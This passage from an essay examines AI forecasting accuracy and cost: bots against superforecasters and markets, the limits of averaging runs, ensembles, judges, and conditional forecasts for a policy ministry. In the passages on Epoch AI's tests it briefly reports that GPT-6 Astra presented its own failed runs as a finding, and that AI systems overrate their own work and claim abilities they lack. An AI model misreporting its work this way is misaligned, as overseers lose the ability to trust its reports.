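The difference between the two sets of questions could matter more. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, and up to 3,076 for AI systems. To compare forecasters who answered different questions, the Institute uses the market as a measure of difficulty:

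adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market price's Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market averaged 0.1003. Subtracting the market's score from theirs gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had an easier or harder mix of questions, and correcting for this changed their score by only 0.0006. With just 57 questions, their lead over the market is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016.

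Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus's analysis supports the objection for most of the leaderboard. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. The comparison is slightly harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which nobody had seen. Even so, the Institute's own baseline models scored only 51.5 out of 100 without the price, barely above the 50 they would have scored by always answering 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it.

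Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. When tested individually, both did better than the market (p = 0.004 for Cassi and p = 0.017 for the superforecasters). Dominus thinks it is fair to test them individually because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters had also seen the market price, and some mentioned it in their explanations. Copying the price can therefore explain much of the leaderboard, but it doesn't explain why Cassi does as well as the superforecasters.

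Murphy's 58-cent forecasts fit this pattern. They clearly beat the base rates on data series, but on market questions their advantage over repeating the market price was too small to distinguish from chance. Overall, they scored 2.4 points higher than the forecasts Cassi had submitted in late 2025. The test used past events, and a check found that 1.5% of the system's search results contained information from after the forecast date. The result still suggests that a forecast costing less than a dollar can match one from a leading system of the time. Cassi's current system seems to have no published cost.

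Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market in forecasting the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. According to the system's explanation of its forecast for one meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. In September 2025, the superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s and the AI system's forecast fell below 90% for a time. The central bank makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year, so the test provides limited evidence. But most policy questions have no market price, and an AI system that depends on one would do worse on them.

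### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus compares people and bots more directly by having current professional forecasters and bots forecast the same new questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one and does the same for the ten best bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions.

On a yes-or-no question, the score is roughly 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 for the bots means they typically gave that outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%.

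| Season | Bot team's score | Significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest result, a gap of 0.26 points between the teams (p = 0.935), which corresponds to about a quarter of one per cent in probability. The data can't show that the teams are exactly equal. In spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have had a true lead of nearly five points. But a lead like the one they had in 2025 is now very unlikely. Good Judgment's July article still cited Metaculus for the claim that professionals were winning every competition "by a large margin", which is inconsistent with both 2026 results.

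The best people still forecast better than the best individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Part of the bots' near-tie therefore comes from combining forecasts from several systems. A buyer who wants that accuracy may have to pay for several systems, which would still cost only tens of dollars per question at FutureSearch's price.

Robert de Neufville, who knows human forecasting well and works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville says the models are now close. On 20 August, bots held first, fourth and fifth place in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots.

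Nearly all this evidence is about the near future. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved within about five months. ForecastBench includes forecasts up to ten years ahead, but only those for 7, 30 and 90 days had known outcomes in Murphy's test set. For Alexander's question about colds in 2040, the best available check was to compare FutureSearch's answer of 7% with other forecasts. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how the question is read. This agreement suggests that a skilled person would have given an answer close to FutureSearch's, but all three forecasts could be wrong.

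## What more compute per forecast buys

A buyer unhappy with a one-dollar forecast could spend a hundred dollars on the same question. They could use the extra compute to repeat the forecast and average the answers, search more in each run, or run a stronger model. The effect of repeating the forecast is the easiest to calculate.

### Why repetition helps and then stops helping

Suppose an agent forecasts the same event twice, giving 20% and then 40%, and the event doesn't happen. The two Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The average forecast, 30%, scores 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts, since each is 0.1 away from their mean.

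More generally, let m be the average forecast the agent would give on a question over unlimited runs, v the variance of single runs around m, and y the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The mean of n independent runs varies around m with a variance of only v/n, so:

expected squared error = (m − y)² + v/n

Averaging both terms over many questions gives the expected Brier score:

expected Brier score = b + V/n

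V is the average variance between runs, and b is the error that all the runs share. More runs reduce only V/n.

Two measured scores are enough to estimate b and V. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answer 1,587 ForecastBench questions with the help of web search. One run per question scored 0.1517, and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1417. The difference between them is nine tenths of V, so V is about 0.0111 and b about 0.1406. The formula then gives the expected score for any number of runs:

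| Runs per question | Expected Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1517 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1461 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.1428 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1417 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.1411 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.1407 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 0.1406 | 100% |

Going from 10 runs to 100 would improve the score by only about 0.001. If each run takes 25,000–50,000 tokens, as in Murphy's system, the extra 90 runs would keep one chip busy for only about 8 to 15 minutes at the average rate of DeepSeek's service.

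The ministry in the earlier example could therefore cut most of its compute. Going from 20 runs per question to 200, one of its three tenfold increases, would improve the Brier score by about 0.0005 if its agent's runs varied as much as GPT-5.1's. Without that increase, the total falls from 45,000 chip-hours to 4,500.

The runs might vary more on harder questions, but forecasts lie between 0 and 1, so their variance can't exceed 0.25. Even at that maximum, where half the runs forecast 0% and half forecast 100%, 250 runs bring the expected score within 0.001 of the lowest value that more runs could achieve.

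Rare events are a partial exception, because errors on them barely change the Brier score. Forecasting 1% for an event with a true chance of 0.1% adds less than 0.0001 to the expected score, but a tenfold error in the probability of a catastrophe could matter a great deal. If the standard deviation across runs is as large as their mean, it takes 100 runs to estimate that mean to within about 10%. Averaging more runs would not reduce an error they all share.

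An earlier experiment shows the same flattening directly. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and tests it on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, among others. The researchers generated 50 forecasts per question and repeatedly drew groups of different sizes from them. The Brier score fell sharply as the group grew from one forecast to five, and modestly from five to 15, and they settled on ten. This flattening is roughly what the formula implies, since five runs remove 80% of the variance between runs and 15 remove 93%.

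On a set of ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues measured 0.1182 for a single forecast and 0.1140 for the mean of ten, which puts V at about 0.0047, less than half the value for GPT-5.1. But another comparison they made on the same questions gives 0.1199 for a single forecast, which would raise V to 0.0066, so estimates of V are rough. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also reports a smaller gain, for a model trained to minimise its Brier score, which scored 0.1655 with one sample and 0.1610 with the median of five.

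How the forecasts are averaged hardly matters. In the Bridgewater test, the mean, the median and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts all scored between 0.1138 and 0.1142. Recalibrating the averaged forecasts by pushing them away from 50% improved the score more, from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This took practically no compute and improved the score more than adding the other nine runs had.

That gain may have been specific to models that hedge too much. When Yuan and colleagues applied the same correction to GPT-5.1's forecasts, the score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

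### Combining different models

Repeated runs of one model share its knowledge and its habits, whereas different models may make different mistakes. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, with an expected squared error of σ² each, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and errors average about zero. Squaring the mean of the n errors gives n squares, each worth σ² on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different errors, each worth ρσ². Dividing the sum by n² gives:

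expected Brier score = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the score approaches ρσ². Repeated runs are a special case in which σ² = b + V and ρσ² = b. For GPT-5.1, ρ is then about 0.93.

Suppose five different models each scored 0.1517 alone, with a correlation of 0.85 between their errors. Their mean would score about 0.1335, lower than any number of GPT-5.1 runs could reach. The 0.85 is invented, and the real correlation might well be higher, because the models are trained on much the same text and use the same news. It can't be near zero, because some of the error comes from chance in the outcome itself, which every forecaster shares. If an event has a true chance of 70%, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21.

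Bot makers try to find models that make different errors. Metaculus recommends combining three to seven runs from several families of models. Jan Flatley-Feldman, who built nostreambot, the best open-source bot in the spring 2026 tournament, included xAI's Grok because its errors correlated only weakly with the other models' errors. The forecasting company Mantic got its best experimental results from a mix of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and an open model that Mantic had trained. But in Metaculus's spring survey, bots that combined different models did no better than the others (r = −0.10, p = 0.54).

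Combining more bots can also make the result worse. Metaculus ranked the spring bots by their scores on other questions and built teams of increasing size, starting from the top. Against the professionals, the top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. The team of four did best, but with only 99 questions, the differences among these small teams could easily be chance. Beyond ten bots, scores declined until they levelled off at around 50 bots.

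The summer results were similar. The top ten bots nearly tied with the professionals, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which means it typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals did. Every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten.

The formula doesn't capture this because it assumes all the forecasters are equally good. Adding a bot to a large team moves the average slightly towards that bot's forecast. This helps only if the product of the bot's error and the team's error is, on average, smaller than the team's squared error. A mediocre bot can meet this condition if its mistakes differ enough from the team's, but not if it makes the same mistakes in a more extreme form. Metaculus uses the median for yes-or-no questions, so the rule applies only approximately.

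A developer could give weak models less weight instead of leaving them out, but learning the weights takes questions with known answers, which compute can't easily supply. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (Zhang and Amini, 2026) analyses models that vote on answers and splits the avoidable error of the learned weights into two parts. One part shrinks as each model generates more answers per question, and the other shrinks with the square root of the number of questions with known answers. Once the second part dominates, generating more answers per question hardly helps, and halving the error takes four times as many questions. If the questions are about future events, the developer has to wait for those events to learn the answers.

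### Whether bots that spend more score higher

Tournament results include every way of using extra compute, but they are harder to interpret than experiments. The strongest evidence for using more comes from the fall 2025 tournament, in which prize winners averaged about 28 model calls per question, compared with about seven for other bots (p = 0.022).

This comparison covers 29 prize winners and only ten non-winners. It also doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of effort. According to Metaculus, the non-winners had mostly spent very little time on their bots, while everyone who reported at least 80 hours of work won a prize. A carefully built bot probably makes more calls and has fewer bugs. Still, several bot makers reported that making fewer forecasts per question to save money had backfired.

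In spring 2026 the link was weaker. Across 39 bots, score had a correlation of 0.17 with cost per question (p = 0.30) and 0.20 with the number of model calls (p = 0.21). With so few bots, a 95% confidence interval for the cost correlation runs from about −0.15 to 0.46, so the data are consistent with anything from a weak negative correlation to a moderate positive one. The costs are the bot makers' own estimates, and only prize winners had to answer the survey. Metaculus tested 33 bot features this way, and none had a significant link with score after correction for the number of tests.

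If most of the spending goes on repeated runs, we should expect only a weak correlation between spending and accuracy. With GPT-5.1's values, going from five runs to 50 improves the Brier score by 0.002. That difference would be hard to detect in a tournament of about 300 questions even if two bots were otherwise identical, and real bots differ in many other ways.

The same survey found a slightly negative correlation between combining several forecasts and scoring well (r = −0.19, p = 0.24). This is weak evidence against averaging, and the controlled experiments provide much more direct evidence for it. In the fall, 86% of winners already combined forecasts, so if the spring was similar, there were few bots that didn't combine forecasts to compare against.

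### More search

Search can lower b, the error that averaging more runs doesn't reduce, by finding facts that all the runs would otherwise lack. Alur and colleagues tested their system on live prediction markets with and without search. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. On another 1,750 markets that were still open, the forecasts made with search were much closer to the market price, which the system couldn't see.

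This test compares search with no search, so it doesn't measure how much additional searches help a bot that already searches. The evidence on that is weaker. The number of research services a bot used had a correlation of 0.42 with its score in fall 2025, but only 0.19 (p = 0.23) in spring 2026. Using several services seems to matter more than choosing the right one. Metaculus compared search services over three seasons and found none that was consistently better.

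What the agent looks for may matter more than how many services it uses. In the spring, bots tended to score higher if they read web pages directly (r = 0.33), checked similar questions or markets (r = 0.34), or researched subquestions (r = 0.24). Metaculus suggests putting more work into research than into reasoning, though these correlations were also not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

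Searching for evidence on the points where forecasts disagree seems particularly efficient. Alur and colleagues gave a supervising model ten forecasts of each question, with the reasoning behind them. The supervisor identified where the forecasts disagreed, such as on the base rate, and searched for evidence on those points. Its own forecast replaced the average of the ten only when its confidence in the change was high. This improved the score from 0.1140, for the plain average, to 0.1125. A supervisor that reasoned about the ten forecasts without searching scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average. Part of the difference between the two supervisors may come from the confidence rule, which the second didn't have.

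Longer searches can increase compute much faster than more runs do. In the earlier example of a model that rereads its whole history at every step, ten steps meant reading 45,000 tokens of history. With 120 steps, the model would read about 7.1 million, almost 160 times as many. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, allows searches of that length, with up to 120 rounds of tool use and 400 tool calls per forecast. At the average rate of DeepSeek's service, one chip would take about 24 minutes to read 7.1 million tokens. Caching the history, or replacing it with short notes as Murphy did, would avoid most of that work.

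### A stronger model

For a long time, the choice of model mattered most. Metaculus reports that in the first four tournaments, simple bots with a single prompt reached the top five if they used one of the best models available. Metaculus's own basic bot won in early 2025 with OpenAI's o1 and came second the next quarter with o3.

By the fall of 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers in the survey were using a leading model, and the scaffold, meaning the program around the model, began to make a visible difference. The five best bots scored 5 to 11 points per question more than Metaculus's basic bot with a comparable model. The basic bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress. A user who doesn't want to build one can get a similar improvement by waiting for newer models, though competitors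 will have those models too.

In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's basic bots reached the top ten. That suggests scaffolds had become more important, but the basic bots may also have used older models. The newest model among the best twelve basic bots was GPT-5.2. Of all the features in the survey, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the highest correlation with score (r = 0.42, p = 0.007 before correction).

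A model can also use more compute by reasoning for longer before it answers. Metaculus ran two models with the same prompt at different reasoning settings. GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 points with a high reasoning setting and 6.5 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.9 and 6.2. The confidence intervals overlap widely, but both models scored higher with more reasoning. GPT-5.1 at its high setting scored 11.3, more than GPT-5.2, so a newer version isn't always better.

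So a sensible buyer would start with one of the best current models and a good search process, run it five to ten times, and spend any remaining money on better research instead of more runs. A stronger model may use several times as much compute per token, but it can reduce the error that all the runs share, which additional runs can't do.

### Whether better methods can lower the floor

The floor b applies to one agent and one way of combining its answers. It includes chance in the world, which no forecaster can remove, but also missed facts and bad reasoning. If most of it is chance, analysis will continue to need little compute, because more compute could remove little of the remaining error. But a better method might make good use of far more compute if most of the floor is correctable.

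Some of this error is clearly correctable. On Bridgewater's 1,610 market questions, the AI system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106. So at least 0.020 of the system's score was avoidable error. That is several times what unlimited extra runs could have removed, if V was similar to the values above. But the market price reflects the research and money of many people, so this result doesn't prove that an AI system could improve as much with more compute.

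Yuan and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they used the forecaster from which b and V were estimated above. Their method starts by having Claude Opus 4.7 write questions logically related to the original. For an election, one question might be whether a candidate will win by at least 1%, and another whether the same candidate will win by at least 5%. If the agent gives 40% for the first and 50% for the second, at least one forecast must be wrong. Arithmetic can make them consistent, for example by setting both to 45%, but it can't determine which forecast was better.

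The agent forecasts every question in the group, about seven on average. A small model, trained on earlier questions with known outcomes, then reads all the forecasts with their reasoning and revises them. This scored 0.1375, better than both the ten-run average of 0.1417 and the 0.1406 that unlimited runs would approach. It also used fewer runs of the forecaster.

The improvement over a single run is statistically significant (p = 0.0012), but the lead over the ten-run average is not (p = 0.21), so the result is only suggestive evidence that a better method can lower the floor.

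Most of the gain seems to come from reading the reasoning behind the forecasts. When the small model read ten runs of the same question instead of forecasts of related ones, it scored 0.1382, about as good as the main method. When it saw the related forecasts without their reasoning, it scored a worse 0.1476. This makes sense if one run finds something the others miss, as happened with the fixed map images in Murphy's WorldAtlas example. An average of five runs gives that discovery a fifth of the weight, however important it is, while a good reader can recognise that it should decide the forecast.

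Some readers did worse than the average, though, including Murphy's final model and Bridgewater's supervisor without search. Alur and colleagues inspected the supervisor's reasoning and found that language models tend to give too much weight to outlying opinions. Training probably helps correct this. With GPT-5.1 in place of the trained reader, the score was 0.1428, although the difference between the two readers could also be chance (p = 0.17).

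The flattening after about ten runs thus reflects a limit of averaging, and other methods can still improve forecasts. It is unclear how much compute these methods could use. Their gains so far came from a few targeted searches or one extra model reading about seven forecasts, so each question still needs only a small multiple of the usual compute. But Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time kept them from reconciling large numbers of related forecasts. A policy can easily involve hundreds of related forecasts, and a method that improved each one by reading all the others would need much more compute than ten separate runs per question.

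## Policy analysis: reports, branching scenarios and simulations

A probability for one event is rarely enough to make a policy decision. The ministry studying the export rule also has to compare the rule with alternatives, find out what could change the answer, and give its minister a written explanation. Each of these tasks requires more forecasts, and together they multiply the compute needed.

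### The case for thousands of agents

Suppose the ministry compares five options: no new rule, the rule as drafted, and three weaker versions. It cares about 40 outcomes, including the release dates of Chinese models and the rents that data centres in Malaysia can charge. These outcomes depend on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether smuggling rises, whether Chinese factories make more chips, and whether allied countries adopt similar rules.

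Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Forecasting one outcome for each combination would cost $8,192 at FutureSearch's price of $8 per forecast. Because results vary between runs, the ministry orders ten runs of each forecast. It also has two other agents review every run, and each review costs as much as a new forecast.

| What the ministry asks for | Forecasts and reviews in total | Cost at $8 each |
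|---|---|---|
| One outcome under one option | 1 | $8 |
| 40 outcomes | 40 | $320 |
| Five policy options | 200 | $1,600 |
| 1,024 combinations of conditions | 204,800 | $1.6 million |
| Ten runs of each forecast | 2,048,000 | $16.4 million |
| Two reviews of every run | 6,144,000 | $49.2 million |

At five minutes per job, this takes 512,000 agent-hours, so about 3,000 agents would have to work around the clock to finish within a week. A hundred such studies a year would cost nearly as much as OpenAI's research compute did in 2024.

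Each of these requests is reasonable on its own, since governments compare options, conditions matter, and single runs are unreliable. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that it would be crazy to ask people to forecast 1,024 branches, but that for AI systems it might only mean "a bit higher API spend". That fairly describes $8,192 but not $49 million, so whether the extra spending is small depends on which of the multipliers the ministry needs.

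### What a research report costs

The written explanation takes only a small part of the compute. *Not Worth Another Token* (2026) measured a deep-research agent, which searches at length and then writes up what it found. One run used about 261,000 input tokens and 115,000 output tokens. At the reading and writing speeds of DeepSeek's servers, that would keep one chip busy for about a minute and a half. Removing less useful material during the run cut the total from 375,000 tokens to between 115,000 and 212,000, depending on the method.

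Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the full 375,000 tokens would cost a little under $7. But the strongest models often use far more tokens than that. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Those were benchmark tasks rather than policy reports, but they suggest that a demanding report from a top model might cost tens of dollars.

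Longer research seems to improve the result. *MedProbeBench* (2026) tested AI systems on expert-level medical guidelines, which, like policy reports, must combine evidence from many sources. The best ordinary models with web search scored 0.527 to 0.529 at 3 to 10 cents per task. The best deep-research agents scored 0.576 to 0.631 but cost substantially more. Deep-research agents gained most in coverage, which measures how many required claims a system gets right. They averaged 0.435, against 0.331 for models with search.

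These scores still leave a lot of room for improvement, and so do the results of a test much closer to policy analysis, in which Epoch AI tried to automate its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including short research reports, data-centre research and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

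In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. However, Epoch AI would have rejected or asked for revisions to every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

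A report that looks complete can still be unreliable. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Again, none met the standard for employees. So even the best models need a person to check and correct their work, and that person's time may cost the ministry more than the tokens.

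### One agent or several

Giving the work to a team of agents that specialise and check each other can help, but results vary a lot by task. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared seven single-agent and multi-agent arrangements on ten benchmarks, all with GPT-4.1, and found gains on some tasks and losses on others.

The best evidence for using teams of agents comes from writing literature reviews. *Assembling the CREW* (2026) increased the number of agents from one to five while keeping the model the same. Quality generally rose, especially the logic and citations, because different agents could search, criticise and write. Total token use also rose, but the time taken rose only moderately because the agents worked in parallel. However, a language model did much of the scoring, and its scores may not match an expert reader's judgement.

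*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) compared reports by a single agent and a team of agents on why industrial tests had failed. Practitioners preferred the single agent's report in one scenario and the team's in the other. The single agent was about three times as fast and cost about half as much. It used more tokens, but most were cached text it was rereading, while the team used more of the expensive kinds of token.

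In comparisons like these, a team might do better than a single agent just because it has more information, since it usually makes more searches and reads more pages. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of the agents' arrangement from the effect of extra information by giving every arrangement the same tools and turning off web search. They used Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

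| Arrangement | Brier score | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, analyst and forecaster in sequence | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Three independent forecasts, combined | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Three specialists and a coordinator | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Three agents that criticise each other | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Three agents that revise until they agree | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |

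None of the arrangements beat the market price, which scored 0.152. The agents that had to reach agreement did worst, perhaps because they settled on a middle value and lost useful differences of opinion. With only 100 questions, even that result is borderline (p of about 0.08 against each of the three best arrangements). Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming the smaller differences would take 1,500 to 2,000 questions.

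The arrangements differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy. Three of the four coordinated arrangements cost two to four times as much per question as three independent forecasts, and only one of them, the sequence of three roles, scored better, by 0.006. So if a team of agents improves a report, the improvement is more likely to come from the extra searching than from the discussion.

Reviews also cost less than the ministry's $49 million plan assumes. *Agentic Authoring of Interactive Multiview Visualizations in Genomics* (2026) tested agents that make scientific charts. Adding a reviewer raised the cost per run by 6% for a single agent (from $3.28 to $3.49) and by 36% for a team (from $3.65 to $4.98), whereas the ministry allowed for 200%. The single agent without a reviewer was the cheapest agent arrangement and produced charts of comparable quality. A reviewer of forecasts might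 have to repeat some of the research, which would cost more, but it wouldn't normally have to repeat all of it.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

The ministry could instead order 100 complete reports and use the best one. This would be a good use of many agents if somebody could tell which was best.

Suppose the quality of drafts follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a judge's scores have a correlation of r with true quality. If the judge picks the highest-scoring of n drafts, the expected gain over a random draft is:

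gain = r × s × m(n)

Here m(n) is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. With a weak judge (r = 0.3), choosing from ten drafts gains 0.46 standard deviations and choosing from 100 gains 0.75. With a better judge (r = 0.6), choosing from only ten gains 0.92. So doubling the judge's correlation improves the chosen draft more than generating ten times as many drafts.

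A developer can estimate r for forecasts by waiting for the outcomes, but this is much harder for policy reports. If the ministry adopts the second option, it never sees what the other four would have done, so it can't easily tell whether the winning report gave the best advice. The natural choice of judge is another copy of the model that wrote the drafts.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., 2026) examines how well models judge their own answers. Two small open models wrote 128 answers to each problem in a set covering mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, then scored them. Even with the best scoring method and plenty of compute, the share of problems where the chosen answer was right averaged 14.3 percentage points below the share where at least one of the 128 was right.

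To see why more compute didn't close this gap, take one correct answer and one incorrect answer, and let p be the probability that the model ranks the incorrect one higher. This error splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias, a consistent preference for the wrong answer, and the second is the variance between repeated judgements. A majority vote of 101 judgements picks the wrong answer only about 2% of the time if p is 0.4, but about 98% of the time if p is 0.6. Repetition makes the judge more consistent, which is useful only if the judge already leans towards the right answer.

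In the experiments, more judging reduced the variance, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that if judging kept increasing, between 91% and 99% of the remaining error would come from bias. Repeated forecasts have a similar error floor, but a report has no outcome that could reveal it.

Having the model score answers in random groups of four, instead of one at a time, helped more than repetition and raised accuracy by up to seven points over the best earlier method. Merging drafts also requires judgement. With one existing merging method, accuracy fell as the number of drafts grew, because the model kept bad material along with good. Scoring the drafts in groups first reversed that decline.

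Frontier models are probably better judges than the small models in these experiments, but they would need to be to capture the large gains available from choosing well among their attempts. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate would rise by 13.0 points, and Claude Fable 5.1's by 20.9, if someone could always pick out a successful attempt among five whenever there was one. A program checks the results on that test, but in research the agent often has to check its own work, and it can be too generous. When Epoch AI had frontier models look for a new training technique, their best efforts achieved 15% of the gains from a method that people had devised. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) concludes that AI cannot yet do so but will claim that it can.

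### Why 1,024 cases need far fewer forecasts

The conditions are by far the largest multiplier in the ministry's plan and the easiest to reduce. Each condition usually depends directly on only a few others, but the plan treats every combination as a separate problem, as if the effect of smuggling depended on all nine other conditions at once.

The probability of any complete combination is a product of conditional probabilities:

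P(x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x₁₀ | x₁, …, x₉)

Suppose smuggling depends directly on only three other conditions: how strictly customs officers check shipments, how high chip prices are, and whether allies adopt the rule. These can combine in 2³ = 8 ways, so eight forecasts of smuggling are enough. If each of the ten conditions depends directly on at most three others, the ministry needs at most 80 conditional forecasts, which cost $640 instead of $8,192. The exact maximum is 63, because the first three conditions in the sequence have fewer than three others before them. An ordinary program can then multiply the forecast probabilities to get the probability of each of the 1,024 cases, all in a fraction of a second.

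The same method works for the outcomes. If each of the 40 outcomes also depends on up to three conditions, the ministry needs 40 × 8 = 320 outcome forecasts and 80 condition forecasts for each policy option. Five options require 2,000 forecasts and cost $16,000, compared with 204,800 forecasts and $1.6 million for the full grid.

This saving depends on choosing the right dependencies. If each condition and outcome depended on six others, each would need 64 forecasts per option, and the total would rise to 16,000 forecasts, or $128,000. Leaving out an important dependency would cost less but give wrong answers, and if every copy of the model omits the same one, additional runs won't reveal the omission.

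Another way to save compute is to skip unlikely cases. If each of the ten conditions has an independent 90% chance of going the expected way, only 56 of the 1,024 cases have two surprises or fewer, but together they cover 93% of the probability. Skipping cases works badly when the conditions have close to even chances, and it is dangerous when the ministry mostly worries about rare disasters, since those may be in the other 968 cases. Wen and Gui's *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* describes WorldFork, a system that splits an event into branching timelines and records how much probability each branch has and how much is still unresolved. This record at least shows when an analysis has dropped some possibilities.

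Long branches also magnify small errors. If a scenario has six steps, each with a true probability of 50% once the previous steps have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 1.6%. A model that gives each step 60% would put the whole scenario at 4.7%, about three times too high. Averaging many runs would not correct this if they all share the same bias.

### When a conditional forecast gives the wrong advice

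A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some other event happens. The ministry wants to know how much the rule itself would change the outcome, and the two answers can differ greatly.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Chinese developers are making fast progress. If they are, the US government has an 80% chance of adopting the rule, and a new Chinese model has a 70% chance of coming out by June. If they aren't, the rule has a 40% chance of being adopted and the model has a 20% chance of coming out by June. Suppose also that the rule has no effect on the release.

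The adopted rule is then a sign of fast progress. Among the cases with the rule, the chance of a release by June is:

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 53%

Among the cases without export controls, the same calculation gives 33%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a minister who compared them would wrongly conclude that export controls speed up Chinese AI a lot.

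The solution is to compare like with like. With fast progress, the chance of a release is 70% whether or not the government adopts the rule, and with slow progress it is 20% either way. Averaging over the two equally likely situations gives 45% with the rule and 45% without it, which correctly shows no effect. In symbols, where z is a factor that influences both the policy and the outcome:

causal probability = Σ P(outcome | policy, z) × P(z)

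Alexander describes this as one way to get causal forecasts from AI, because each additional factor is another variable in the branches. At least one company is trying something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

Holding more variables fixed doesn't always improve the answer. The analyst should hold fixed the factors that influence the government's decision, such as the pace of Chinese progress, but not the factors the rule would change. If the rule pushes developers into smuggling, a comparison at a fixed level of smuggling leaves out part of the rule's effect. Someone has to decide once, for the whole analysis, which factors belong in which group, and a wrong decision distorts all the forecasts that depend on it.

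### How well AI answers conditional questions

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to in November thought AI was still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters.

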